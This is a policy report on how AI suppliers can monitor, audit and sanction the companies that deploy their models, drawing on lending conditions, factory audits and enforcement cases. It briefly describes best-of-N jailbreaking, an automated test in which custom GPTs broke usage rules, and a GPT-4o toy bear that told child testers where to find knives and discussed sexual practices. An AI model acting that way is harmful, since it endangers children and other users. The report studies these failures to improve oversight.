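Banks that lend for dams, mines and pipelines have attached social and environmental conditions for much longer. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, has eight performance standards on matters such as working conditions, pollution and resettlement. Ten banks based the Equator Principles on IFC policies in 2003, and more than a hundred have since signed up.

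Under the principles, a bank sorts projects by risk and requires an assessment and a plan for dealing with any harm. The borrower promises in the loan agreement to follow the plan and report regularly, and outside consultants monitor the riskiest projects. If the borrower breaks these promises, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If the borrower still does not comply within an agreed period, the bank may declare a default, which can allow it to demand repayment.

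Loans for construction projects such as dams are better suited to conditions than most venture deals are. The bank often pays out the money over several years of construction, so it keeps its leverage for longer. Inspectors can also visit a dam and expect it to be much the same a month later, whereas a chatbot may change every week.

Even so, there is little good evidence that the Equator Principles have changed borrowers' conduct. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that adopted them were larger and had better-rated social responsibility policies than other banks. This finding is about lenders, and better-behaved banks may have been more willing to sign. To measure the effect on borrowers, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without the conditions, but banks publish few details about individual projects.

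These conditions can fail. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the borrower follow an environmental and social plan. The IFC could withdraw its support if the borrower broke the agreement, according to the US Supreme Court's 2019 opinion in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. An internal audit found that the borrower had not complied with the plan and that the IFC had not adequately supervised the borrower.

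A lender can leave a project without reducing its funding, as happened with the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Several of the pipeline's banks had signed the Equator Principles, and protesters accused them of ignoring the rights of the Standing Rock Sioux. In 2017 ING sold its $120 million share of the loan to another lender, and the pipeline opened a few months later.

Researchers have found clearer effects from financial covenants, which require a borrower to keep its debts or earnings within set limits. Chava and Roberts (*How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, 2008) compared companies that had just breached a covenant with companies that had narrowly complied. Investment in plant and equipment fell sharply after a breach, when lenders could threaten to call in the loan. So conditions can change what a company does, at least where a breach is easy to measure and the lender's money is at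 risk. An AI safety condition would need a clear test and an investor that expected to lose money if the company failed it.

Small financial incentives are unlikely to be enough to change deployers' safety practices. The interest rate on a sustainability-linked loan changes, often by only about 0.05 percentage points, if the borrower hits or misses a social or environmental target. On a $100 million loan that is $50,000 a year, which few borrowers of that size would notice.

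### Competition, small stakes and short fund lives

Founders with several offers can choose the investor that imposes the fewest safety conditions. This is probably the most serious objection to such conditions, because the most promising start-ups have the most offers. Standard contracts reduce the problem, since founders have less reason to shop around when every fund asks for the same warranties. Limited partners could also reduce it by making similar demands of all their funds. Either approach might still leave out wealthy individuals and companies that invest their own money. Shared standards can also weaken when members leave, as the Equator Principles did in 2024 when JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo withdrew.

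An investor with only 10% of the shares can hold vetoes and information rights if it asked for them in time, because these rights come from the contract. Axios notes that venture firms rarely control a company individually, although together they may own most of it. The lead investor usually negotiates for the whole round, so Paladin's principles sensibly concentrate on deals in which the investor leads. An investor that joins late with a small investment generally has to accept the terms the lead has agreed.

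Venture funds typically last about ten years and aim to sell their holdings within that time. If a harm emerges after the sale, the next owner bears the loss, although some plaintiffs have begun to name a deployer's financial backers in lawsuits. The prospect of a sale can also encourage care. Orrick reports that companies buying AI businesses often demand more detailed warranties than early investors do, and advises start-ups to keep records of their data and AI systems well before a sale. A fund that expects buyers to examine these matters has a financial reason to raise them early. But buyers ask mostly about legal risks and who owns the technology, so a start-up could satisfy them and still have an age check that minors can easily pass.

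## Monitoring and audit rights

A supplier that requires age checks or human review needs a way to find out whether deployers carry them out. It collects a lot of information by providing its service, but very little of it concerns what happens inside the deployer's business. An audit could provide this information, but the public contracts of the main model developers give them no clear right to conduct one.

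### What a supplier sees without an audit

When the companion chatbot start-up opens an account, the model developer records who it is and how it pays. Billing data then shows how much text the start-up sends, to which model and at what hours. Heavy traffic between midnight and 3 a.m. would suggest a consumer product, even if the start-up described a different use on its application form. A cloud host's billing data similarly gives clues to the type of job a customer is running.

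The developer also runs classifiers, programs that score prompts and replies for signs of forbidden use. Scoring one message at a time misses some attacks. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The developer has to keep the messages for a while and analyze them together to recognize the pattern.

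According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default retains no conversation content from its programming interface except for certain "Covered Models", whose prompts and outputs it keeps for 30 days. Staff normally cannot read this material, and only a small group of approved reviewers may do so, for instance after an automated flag. Classification scores may be kept longer than the text, since an older statement, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, gives a retention period of seven years for them. From these scores, a developer could tell that a chatbot's traffic had triggered its self-harm classifier 400 times in March, but not what anyone had written.

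### Contracts that narrow the view

Customers with confidential records often ask for zero data retention, which means Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after returning an answer. A classifier can still score each message as it passes through, but if a parent complains in June about a conversation in May, Anthropic has no record of the conversation to check.

Hosting through a third party can hide all content from the developer, as under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud. Prompts and outputs also stayed inside AWS when customers used Anthropic's earlier models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic later tried to change this for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted either model had to let AWS send this data to Anthropic, which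 would keep it for 30 days and could have people review it. After business customers objected, Anthropic dropped the requirement for the next versions and let businesses decide who reviews flagged activity, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Hosts' rules now vary by model and customer. AWS's *Data retention* describes settings that range from keeping nothing to sharing data with the model's developer, which is mandatory for some models. For certain other models, AWS retains the data without sharing it with the developer. Eligible customers can avoid this retention until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

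Businesses had good reasons to object, since a bank or hospital may have legal duties to keep its records from outsiders. But when a customer chooses who reviews the flags on its own traffic, the supplier learns about a problem only if that reviewer reports it.

### Why traffic does not show practices

A developer that kept every message would still learn little about the start-up's age checks, because it does not see the sign-up page. A fourteen-year-old who signed up by ticking a box may send much the same messages as an adult who showed a passport. Unless the start-up attaches an identifier to each user, the developer may not even know which messages come from the same person.

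The developer could try to estimate ages from what people write. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 80% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, and the start-up has 20,000 users, of whom 1,000 are minors:

minors flagged: 80% × 1,000 = 800

adults flagged: 5% × 19,000 = 950

Fewer than half of the 1,750 flagged users would be minors. An app of the same size with no minors would still have about 1,000 flagged users. The difference is a good reason to look more closely at the start-up, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as a popular character who talks about school. The developer also can't tell from the difference whether the start-up has no age check, a weak one, or a good one that some teenagers have learned to get around.

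Human review leaves even less trace because it happens after the model has replied. If an employer uses Claude to rank job applicants, Anthropic's servers receive the résumés and return the rankings. A manager may then read each application carefully or approve 300 rankings in an hour, but either way the review happens in software that Anthropic never sees.

### The parts of an audit clause

To check a practice, the supplier needs access to the deployer's records, systems or staff. An audit clause has to settle seven matters, and drafting any one of them poorly can make the audit right nearly useless.

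The **trigger** determines when the supplier may start an audit. If the contract requires reasonable suspicion of a breach, the supplier will rarely be able to audit age checks, because the traffic it sees seldom gives grounds for suspicion. A clause that also allows routine or random audits avoids this problem.

Advance notice of an audit gives the deployer time to find documents and make staff available. It also gives the deployer time to repair a faulty sign-up page before the supplier tests it, so a supplier might agree to give 30 days' notice before inspecting records but none before testing the public app.

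The **scope** lists what the inspector may see. If it refers only to compliance with the usage policy, the parties may dispute whether it includes complaint files. A better clause would name sign-up logs, complaints involving minors, safety test results and records of human review, and allow private interviews with staff.

The choice of inspector matters because a model developer may compete with its customers. A start-up would reasonably refuse to show its product plans to a developer that runs its own chatbot, but it might accept inspection by an outside firm that reports only breaches.

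Who pays the inspector can affect what the inspector finds, as research on factories shows. Confidentiality terms also have to protect users, since a companion chatbot's logs may contain the most private things they have ever written. The remedies should include steps short of ending the contract, such as a deadline for fixing problems and a second inspection at the deployer's expense.

AI companies already use audit clauses, but most of these let the customer audit the supplier. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when one company, the controller, has another, the processor, handle personal data for it. Their contract must require the processor to supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance with the article, and to allow and contribute to audits by the controller or an auditor it appoints. The deployer is normally the controller and the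 model developer its processor, so the GDPR helps the deployer audit the developer. OpenAI's data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how customers can use this right. The closest Anthropic's commercial terms come to giving the supplier an audit right is requiring customers to answer questions.

| | GDPR, Article 28 | OpenAI's data processing addendum | Anthropic's commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
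| Who checks whom | Controller checks processor | Customer checks OpenAI | Anthropic questions customer |
| Trigger | None specified | Reasonable written request, where data law requires an audit | Reasonable request for information |
| Notice | None specified | No period specified; one audit a year at most | None specified |
| Scope | Compliance with the article | Handling of the customer's personal data | Usage policy, including the customer's identity and use of the service |
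| Who inspects | Controller or its chosen auditor | Customer or its representative | Nobody; the customer answers |
| Who pays | Not specified | Customer | Not specified |
| Confidentiality | No rule for audit results | Agreement needed first; results are OpenAI's confidential information | General confidentiality terms |
| Remedy | Regulators can fine either company | None in the clause itself | Suspension |

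Customers' audits of OpenAI must disrupt its business as little as possible, and where the law permits, OpenAI may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. These limits are understandable for a company with so many customers, but a summary covers only the questions the original auditor asked.

Anthropic's current commercial terms give it no express right to enter a customer's premises, examine its systems or appoint an auditor. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gave OpenAI no such right either, and it promised customers copies of OpenAI's own security audits. A newer version took effect in January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). If an automated system flags a customer's use of Bedrock, AWS may ask the customer about that use and may suspend access if the customer is unwilling or unable to comply with the rules. Large customers may have private contracts with stronger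 terms.

A duty to answer questions is weaker than an audit because the deployer writes the answers. If a start-up falsely replies that it verifies every user's age, Anthropic has to discover the lie before it can suspend the start-up for it. An investor with a contractual right to see the start-up's records could well be better able to check.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a supplier can miss a lot of what a customer does, but can confirm much of it from its own records once someone tells it where to look.

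In late 2021, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, the commander won Nadella's support for giving the unit a segregated area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has said its senior executives did not know the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian communications there.

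After press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft conducted an internal review in 2025 and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

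On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings from the mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. Nine days later, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian, whose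 sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Many of the same business records must have existed during the first review. The Guardian's report probably changed the outcome by supplying what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". Reviewers who know the unit, the kind of data and the region can look for matching storage bills. Without those details, they would see nothing unusual in a large storage bill from a defense ministry.

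Some Microsoft staff may have had the information all along. The Guardian cited documents suggesting that Microsoft engineers understood the stored data would include raw intelligence, such as audio files. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures*, report concern among senior staff that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. They add that the inquiry examined conflicts between employees' loyalty to the company and their support for the military. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) concludes in its commentary *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people were the least forthcoming.

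Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the company released in June 2026, reports that Covington completed its work without changing its factual findings. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company announced changes in five areas:

1. stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts for national security work;
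2. a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
3. periodic reviews of its usage rules and how they apply when a project or the political situation changes;
4. more guidance for employees on what the rules mean in practice;
5. a new channel through which employees can report misuse, anonymously if they wish.

Davies and Abraham note that the summary does not mention the departures of the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, objects that The Guardian, not Microsoft's own human rights checks, identified the misuse. The reporting channel partly addresses this objection, since employees who understood the project would have had a way to report their concerns. But the summary mentions no new right to inspect a customer's systems, so Microsoft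 would still depend on its employees, contract reviews or press reports to discover a similar project.

### Facebook and its app developers

Facebook had a similar problem with companies that built apps on its platform. In the early 2010s, a person who installed an app could also give its developer access to data about their friends, most of whom had never heard of the app. Facebook's terms banned developers from selling this data. In its 2019 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access, and relied on them to agree to its terms.

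Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. He obtained data through them on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate, and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. After The Guardian reported this in December 2015, Facebook removed the app and demanded that Kogan and the consultancy certify that they had deleted the data. Both did, and Facebook accepted their word.

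In March 2018, The New York Times and The Observer reported that copies of the data still existed. Facebook then hired a digital forensics firm to examine Cambridge Analytica's systems, more than two years after the first report. The firm's staff were at Cambridge Analytica's London office when Britain's data protection regulator asked them to leave so that they would not compromise its own investigation.

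Sandy Parakilas, who worked on developers' compliance with Facebook's privacy rules in 2011 and 2012, told The Guardian that the company had a contractual right to audit developers but that he had never seen it audit a developer's systems. An audit right gives developers little reason to obey the rules if the company never uses it.

The FTC's order of 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty, imposed specific duties on Facebook for developers that receive its users' data. Facebook must:

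- obtain a certificate from each developer every year that it complies with Facebook's terms, and that each type of data it receives has a permitted purpose;
- refuse or end access to data that a developer does not certify;
- monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and assess, audit or otherwise test their compliance at least once a year;
- base its penalties only on the seriousness of the violation, the developer's history or malice, and the law.

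The last duty responds to the FTC's allegation that Facebook considered a developer's financial value when enforcing its rules. A model supplier would face the same temptation with a large customer. The order still uses developers' certificates, but Facebook can no longer rely on them alone. It also leaves Facebook considerable choice over methods, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect a particular developer's servers.

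Facebook's own controls also failed. In 2018 the company promised to cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person had not used the app for 90 days. In July 2020 it disclosed that about 5,000 developers had kept receiving data after the cutoff. An audit of those developers might have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in Facebook's systems.

### What factory auditors miss

Clothing and electronics brands have been auditing companies they do not own for much longer. Their codes require factories to meet standards on wages, working hours and safety, and either the brand or the factory hires auditors to check.

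Some of these audits have failed disastrously. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, a respected labor standard, weeks earlier. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of the factories inside, but the code they used did not cover structural safety.

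Factories can also deceive auditors by keeping false time sheets or coaching workers before interviews. Sarosh Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) found that nearly half of a very large set of audits rested on false or unreliable information. Mark Anner (2012) examined 805 audits by the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body with corporate members. The audits concentrated on wages, hours and safety, and gave much less attention to whether workers could form independent unions. Violations of union rights are harder to detect than a blocked fire exit, because a manager's threat to dismiss union members leaves little physical evidence. Anner also argues that companies have less interest in finding these violations, because unions reduce managers' control.

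The choice of auditor affects the results. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

- a member of the team had audited the same factory before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- the team was all male;
- the factory paid for the audit.

The researchers could count only the violations that auditors reported, so they could not be sure how many each team missed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat solved this problem by measuring pollution separately. The law, rather than a brand's code, required industrial plants there to hire private auditors to test their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other,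 they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just within the legal limit when their pollution was well above it. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution. This is unusually strong evidence that auditors' incentives matter. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. The regulator could also close the plants, whereas most AI deployers face no comparable threat from a supplier.

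### What an informative audit of a deployer would need

An auditor should begin by testing the product from outside, which needs little cooperation from the deployer. Testers could pose as fourteen-year-olds and try to open accounts on the companion chatbot. If one attempt in ten succeeds, 30 independent attempts have about a 96% chance of revealing the weakness. The FTC has used a similar method to test whether American shops sell violent video games to children. In 2000, 85% of unaccompanied underage shoppers were able to buy games rated for people over 17, compared with only 13% in the survey published in 2013. The FTC would have learned far less about the shops' conduct by reading their sales policies.

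Human review calls for a different test, which could use the supplier's own records. Anthropic might select 100 requests at random from an employer's traffic and give an outside auditor their times and reference numbers. The employer would then have to produce the record of each review, showing who made it, how long it took and whether the reviewer changed the result. Because the employer doesn't choose the cases, it cannot show only its best ones. Under a no-retention contract, the supplier could still keep the reference numbers without the text. If reviewers approved every ranking within five seconds, it would be hard to say they had "meaningfully" reviewed them, as Anthropic's usage policy puts it.

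The auditor should also speak to the deployer's staff without their managers present, and give them a way to report problems later. Engineers at the start-up will know whether someone disabled the age check to improve sign-up numbers. But they may fear for their jobs, so the contract should forbid the start-up from punishing anyone who talks to the auditor.

The results from Gujarat and from Short, Toffel and Hugill are reasons not to let the start-up choose and pay its auditor. Card networks already require some merchants to use outside security assessors, so independent inspection is familiar in business. A model developer could charge all its customers a small fee, assign auditors from an approved list, replace them regularly, and have a second team repeat some of the auditors' tests. But the developer would also have a reason to prefer lenient auditors, because it earns money from the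 customers they inspect. Publishing the number of audits and failures would make leniency easier to notice.

Because software changes often, the contract should also require a new test when the deployer replaces its model, redesigns its sign-up page or opens the product to a new group of users. Outside testing is cheap enough to repeat without warning, whereas an examination of records might happen once a year.

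Cost is the main obstacle to doing this for every customer. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers that each pay it $20,000 a year, and adds a 1% charge to pay for audits:

10,000 × $20,000 × 1% = $2 million

If a full audit costs $20,000, the fund pays for 100 a year, which works out to one audit per century for the average customer. The developer would have to spend most of the money on products where failure could do serious harm, such as companion chatbots and medical apps, and use its automated flags to decide which of them to audit first. It should still choose some customers at random, because it might otherwise never audit a deployer that has a no-retention contract and a chatbot that shows no obvious problems.

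## Suspension and termination in practice

A model developer that finds a deployer breaking its rules can respond with anything from a warning to a permanent ban. Developers publish little about how they enforce their rules against businesses, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few cases reported in the press.

### From a warning to termination

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination among the company's sanctions. OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when choosing between them. It can also restrict a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions) or remove it from the GPT Store, where other people can find it. Anthropic also uses warnings, suspension and termination. Klyman mentions limits on the number of queries a user can send.

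The milder sanctions seem better suited to most failures of safety practice. If the companion chatbot start-up had a weak age check, the developer could give it two weeks to install a better one. If the start-up missed the deadline, the developer could lower its rate limit, the cap on how much text a customer can send in a given time. The app would keep working for existing users, but the start-up could not grow until it fixed the check. If it still did not fix the check, the developer could withdraw a feature, such as voice, and then suspend the account, which would stop the whole app. Starting with a warning would be too slow if a character in the app were encouraging users to harm themselves.

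Developers also restrict individual requests, which can affect a deployer that has done nothing wrong. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, a deployer whose product suddenly gave worse answers might look for the fault in its own software.

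Few governments tell developers to impose any of these sanctions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions, and suspending or terminating the service. Klyman notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House require a developer to enforce its usage policy.

### Notice and appeal

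Standard terms let a developer suspend a customer much faster than it can end the contract. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms required the company to give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a particular reason, and a customer in serious breach also had 30 days to fix the breach. Suspension had no waiting period. Anthropic promised only reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the customer had fixed the cause.

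This makes sense where a delay would let the harm continue, but it means the 30 days protect a small deployer less than they appear to. A start-up that sells only chatbot conversations loses its whole product on the first day of a suspension. If the suspension lasts a month, its users may have left before anyone decides whether to end the contract.

On its page, OpenAI states only that it "may" notify a customer of its decision and the reasons. A customer who disagrees can email the company or contact support, and OpenAI "may" reassess the case. It commits to reversing the sanction if the appeal succeeds. ConductAtlas cautions that business customers may have no contractual right to this appeal unless their own agreement includes one. Users in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which provides for internal complaints and out-of-court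 dispute settlement. These rights apply only to services the act covers, and the developers' EU reports mainly concern their consumer products.

A suspension can also extend beyond the conduct that caused it. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites recent reports of a company losing access to Claude across its whole organization, and raises the question of whether administrators can still manage accounts, appeals and bills when that happens. The post is weak evidence of how often this occurs, but the question is relevant to any company that runs its product and its staff's tools on the same account.

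To contest a suspension, the start-up would need to know which rule it had broken and see some of the evidence, such as a few of the flagged conversations. Under a no-retention contract, it may be unable to see those conversations unless it has kept its own copies.

### Accounts banned and bans reversed

Anthropic publishes totals for each half-year. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which it updated in July. Earlier totals are in the January 2026 and August 2025 editions and in a predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

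| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain either change on the page. It may have gained many more users, or faced more of the fake accounts that distillers and other abusers open in bulk. The higher success rate suggests that its detection also caught more innocent people, although more lenient reviewers would also have raised the rate.

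The number of mistaken bans is hard to estimate. At least 42,000 of the bans did not survive review. If accounts whose owners never appealed had been wrongly banned at the same rate as those whose owners did, the total would be much higher:

10.6% × 11.4 million ≈ 1.2 million

The true figure is probably well below that, because someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But some honest customers also give up without appealing.

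OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests for data and reports of child sexual abuse material for the first half of 2026, including 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material. It gives no overall totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI also files yearly data on its moderation in the EU, but counts warnings in the same category as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI may also record several actions against one piece of content. The suspension figure is therefore not a count of customers who lost access.

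None of these publications separates business deployers from individual users. Anthropic's totals cover breaches of its consumer and commercial terms together, so a suspended medical app serving 50,000 patients would count the same as one fake account. OpenAI's EU report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but does not list the programming interface that deployers use to access its models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai, the company's chatbot.

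European regulation may produce fuller reports on ChatGPT. The EU imposed stricter duties on it in August 2026, and the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* says these include assessing risks to minors and to users' well-being. The duties apply because ChatGPT itself reaches at least 45 million Europeans a month, so the reports are unlikely to reveal much about how OpenAI treats the companies that build on its models.

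### What developers disclose about enforcement

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University, scored ten leading developers on disclosure in 2023. All ten published which uses they allowed and forbade. Klyman reports that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

Overall transparency seems to have worsened since then. In the 2025 index, 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the companies and the questions, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The score also covers topics other than enforcement, such as training data, computing power and what happens after a model's release, so a company could raise its score without explaining any of its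 suspensions.

A developer could publish how many business customers it had warned or suspended, for which breaches, and how many had regained access after fixing the problem. These figures would be more useful for judging safety conditions than a total of banned accounts. A developer that had suspended few businesses might have to combine categories to avoid identifying them, but it could still publish the combined figures.

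### A test of custom GPTs

Outside researchers can estimate how well a developer enforces its rules by testing products that are already on sale or on display. David Rodriguez, William Seymour, Jose Del Alamo and Jose Such (2025) did this for the GPT Store in *Towards Safer Chatbots*. They examined 782 custom GPTs in three categories that OpenAI's policies address directly: romantic companions, cybersecurity and academic work. Their test was fully automated:

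1. Software searched the store and collected chatbots in the three categories.
2. It sent each chatbot requests designed to tempt it into breaking a policy, such as asking for a finished essay to hand in.
3. A language model read the replies and judged whether they complied.

The researchers checked the automated judge against human-labeled replies, and it scored 0.975 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. In the main test, 58.7% of the chatbots, about 459, gave at least one reply that broke the rules. All of these chatbots were still publicly available, although OpenAI had rules and a review process for the store.

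The result does not mean that 59% of all custom GPTs in the store break OpenAI's policies, because the researchers chose categories where they expected violations and failed a GPT for a single bad reply. Their requests were also more provocative than most users' would be. The study covers one store at one time, and many makers of custom GPTs are hobbyists rather than companies with paying customers.

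The researchers also tested the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concluded that most of the violations originated there. Customization tended to amplify weaknesses the models already had. If OpenAI removed every failing chatbot, it would therefore often be punishing the maker for a fault in OpenAI's own model. A supplier that tests products this way should first run the same requests on the uncustomized model, and sanction the deployer only for what the deployer added or failed to prevent.

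### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of the bear and other AI toys in its annual report *Trouble in Toyland*. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced some of them itself.

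OpenAI confirmed within days that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy withdrew its products from sale and announced a safety audit. Later that month it began selling the bear again, after what it described as a week of review, testing and strengthening safeguards. Futurism, a technology news site, then reported that buyers could choose OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models for the bear, so OpenAI appears to have restored FoloToy's access. Neither company published the terms for restoring it.

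The suspension was quick and affected FoloToy immediately. Few companies would stop selling their whole range because of a consumer group's letter, but losing the model left FoloToy with very little to sell. The bear's conversations had presumably passed through OpenAI's servers for as long as it had been on sale, yet nothing in the public account suggests that OpenAI noticed the problem before PIRG did. OpenAI's filters may not have been able to detect that the speaker was a child holding a toy.

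It is also unclear how much FoloToy improved. PIRG had found that the bear's safeguards weakened over long conversations, which take time to test, and a week is a short time to repair such a product. OpenAI could have required an outside retest before restoring access, much as an investor can require one before the next payment, but nobody has said that it did.

### Delphi's imitation candidate

In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that made chatbots imitating real people. A political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, had hired Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions in his manner. The bot told users it was AI, but OpenAI's rules forbade political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. OpenAI said Delphi had knowingly broken these rules.

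The Washington Post reported the suspension after asking the committee how the bot fitted with OpenAI's rules. The committee had by then asked Delphi to replace OpenAI's technology with open-source models. When OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, Delphi took the bot down altogether, although it could probably have kept the bot running without OpenAI.

This breach was easier to establish than a weak age check because anyone who opened the website could see that the bot was campaigning. OpenAI did not need Delphi's records or a promise of better conduct. But here too, OpenAI acted only after outsiders had drawn attention to the product.

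### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor involved a much larger deployer, and OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule. Cursor is an AI coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. It had been OpenAI's customer for nearly four years when SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought it for $60 billion in shares. The purchase closed on August 14, 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and a direct competitor of OpenAI.

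On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of November 12, 76 days later. In the meantime, Cursor could keep the models it had but would not receive new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI could end the contract because of a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel when someone acquires the other. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the clause gave the company a limited time in which to cancel, and that it chose the longest notice the contract allowed.

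OpenAI's reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. For the second example, OpenAI linked to a press report about xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them.

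Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of the tool's user traffic and that the companies were talking, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Truell objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to Gear Live (2026). Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor within hours.

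Programmers could have partly avoided the shutoff by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly. Cursor's autocomplete would still have run on Cursor's own models, according to Gear Live. The law offered Cursor little help, at least in Europe, where rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave but not those whose provider cuts them off (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

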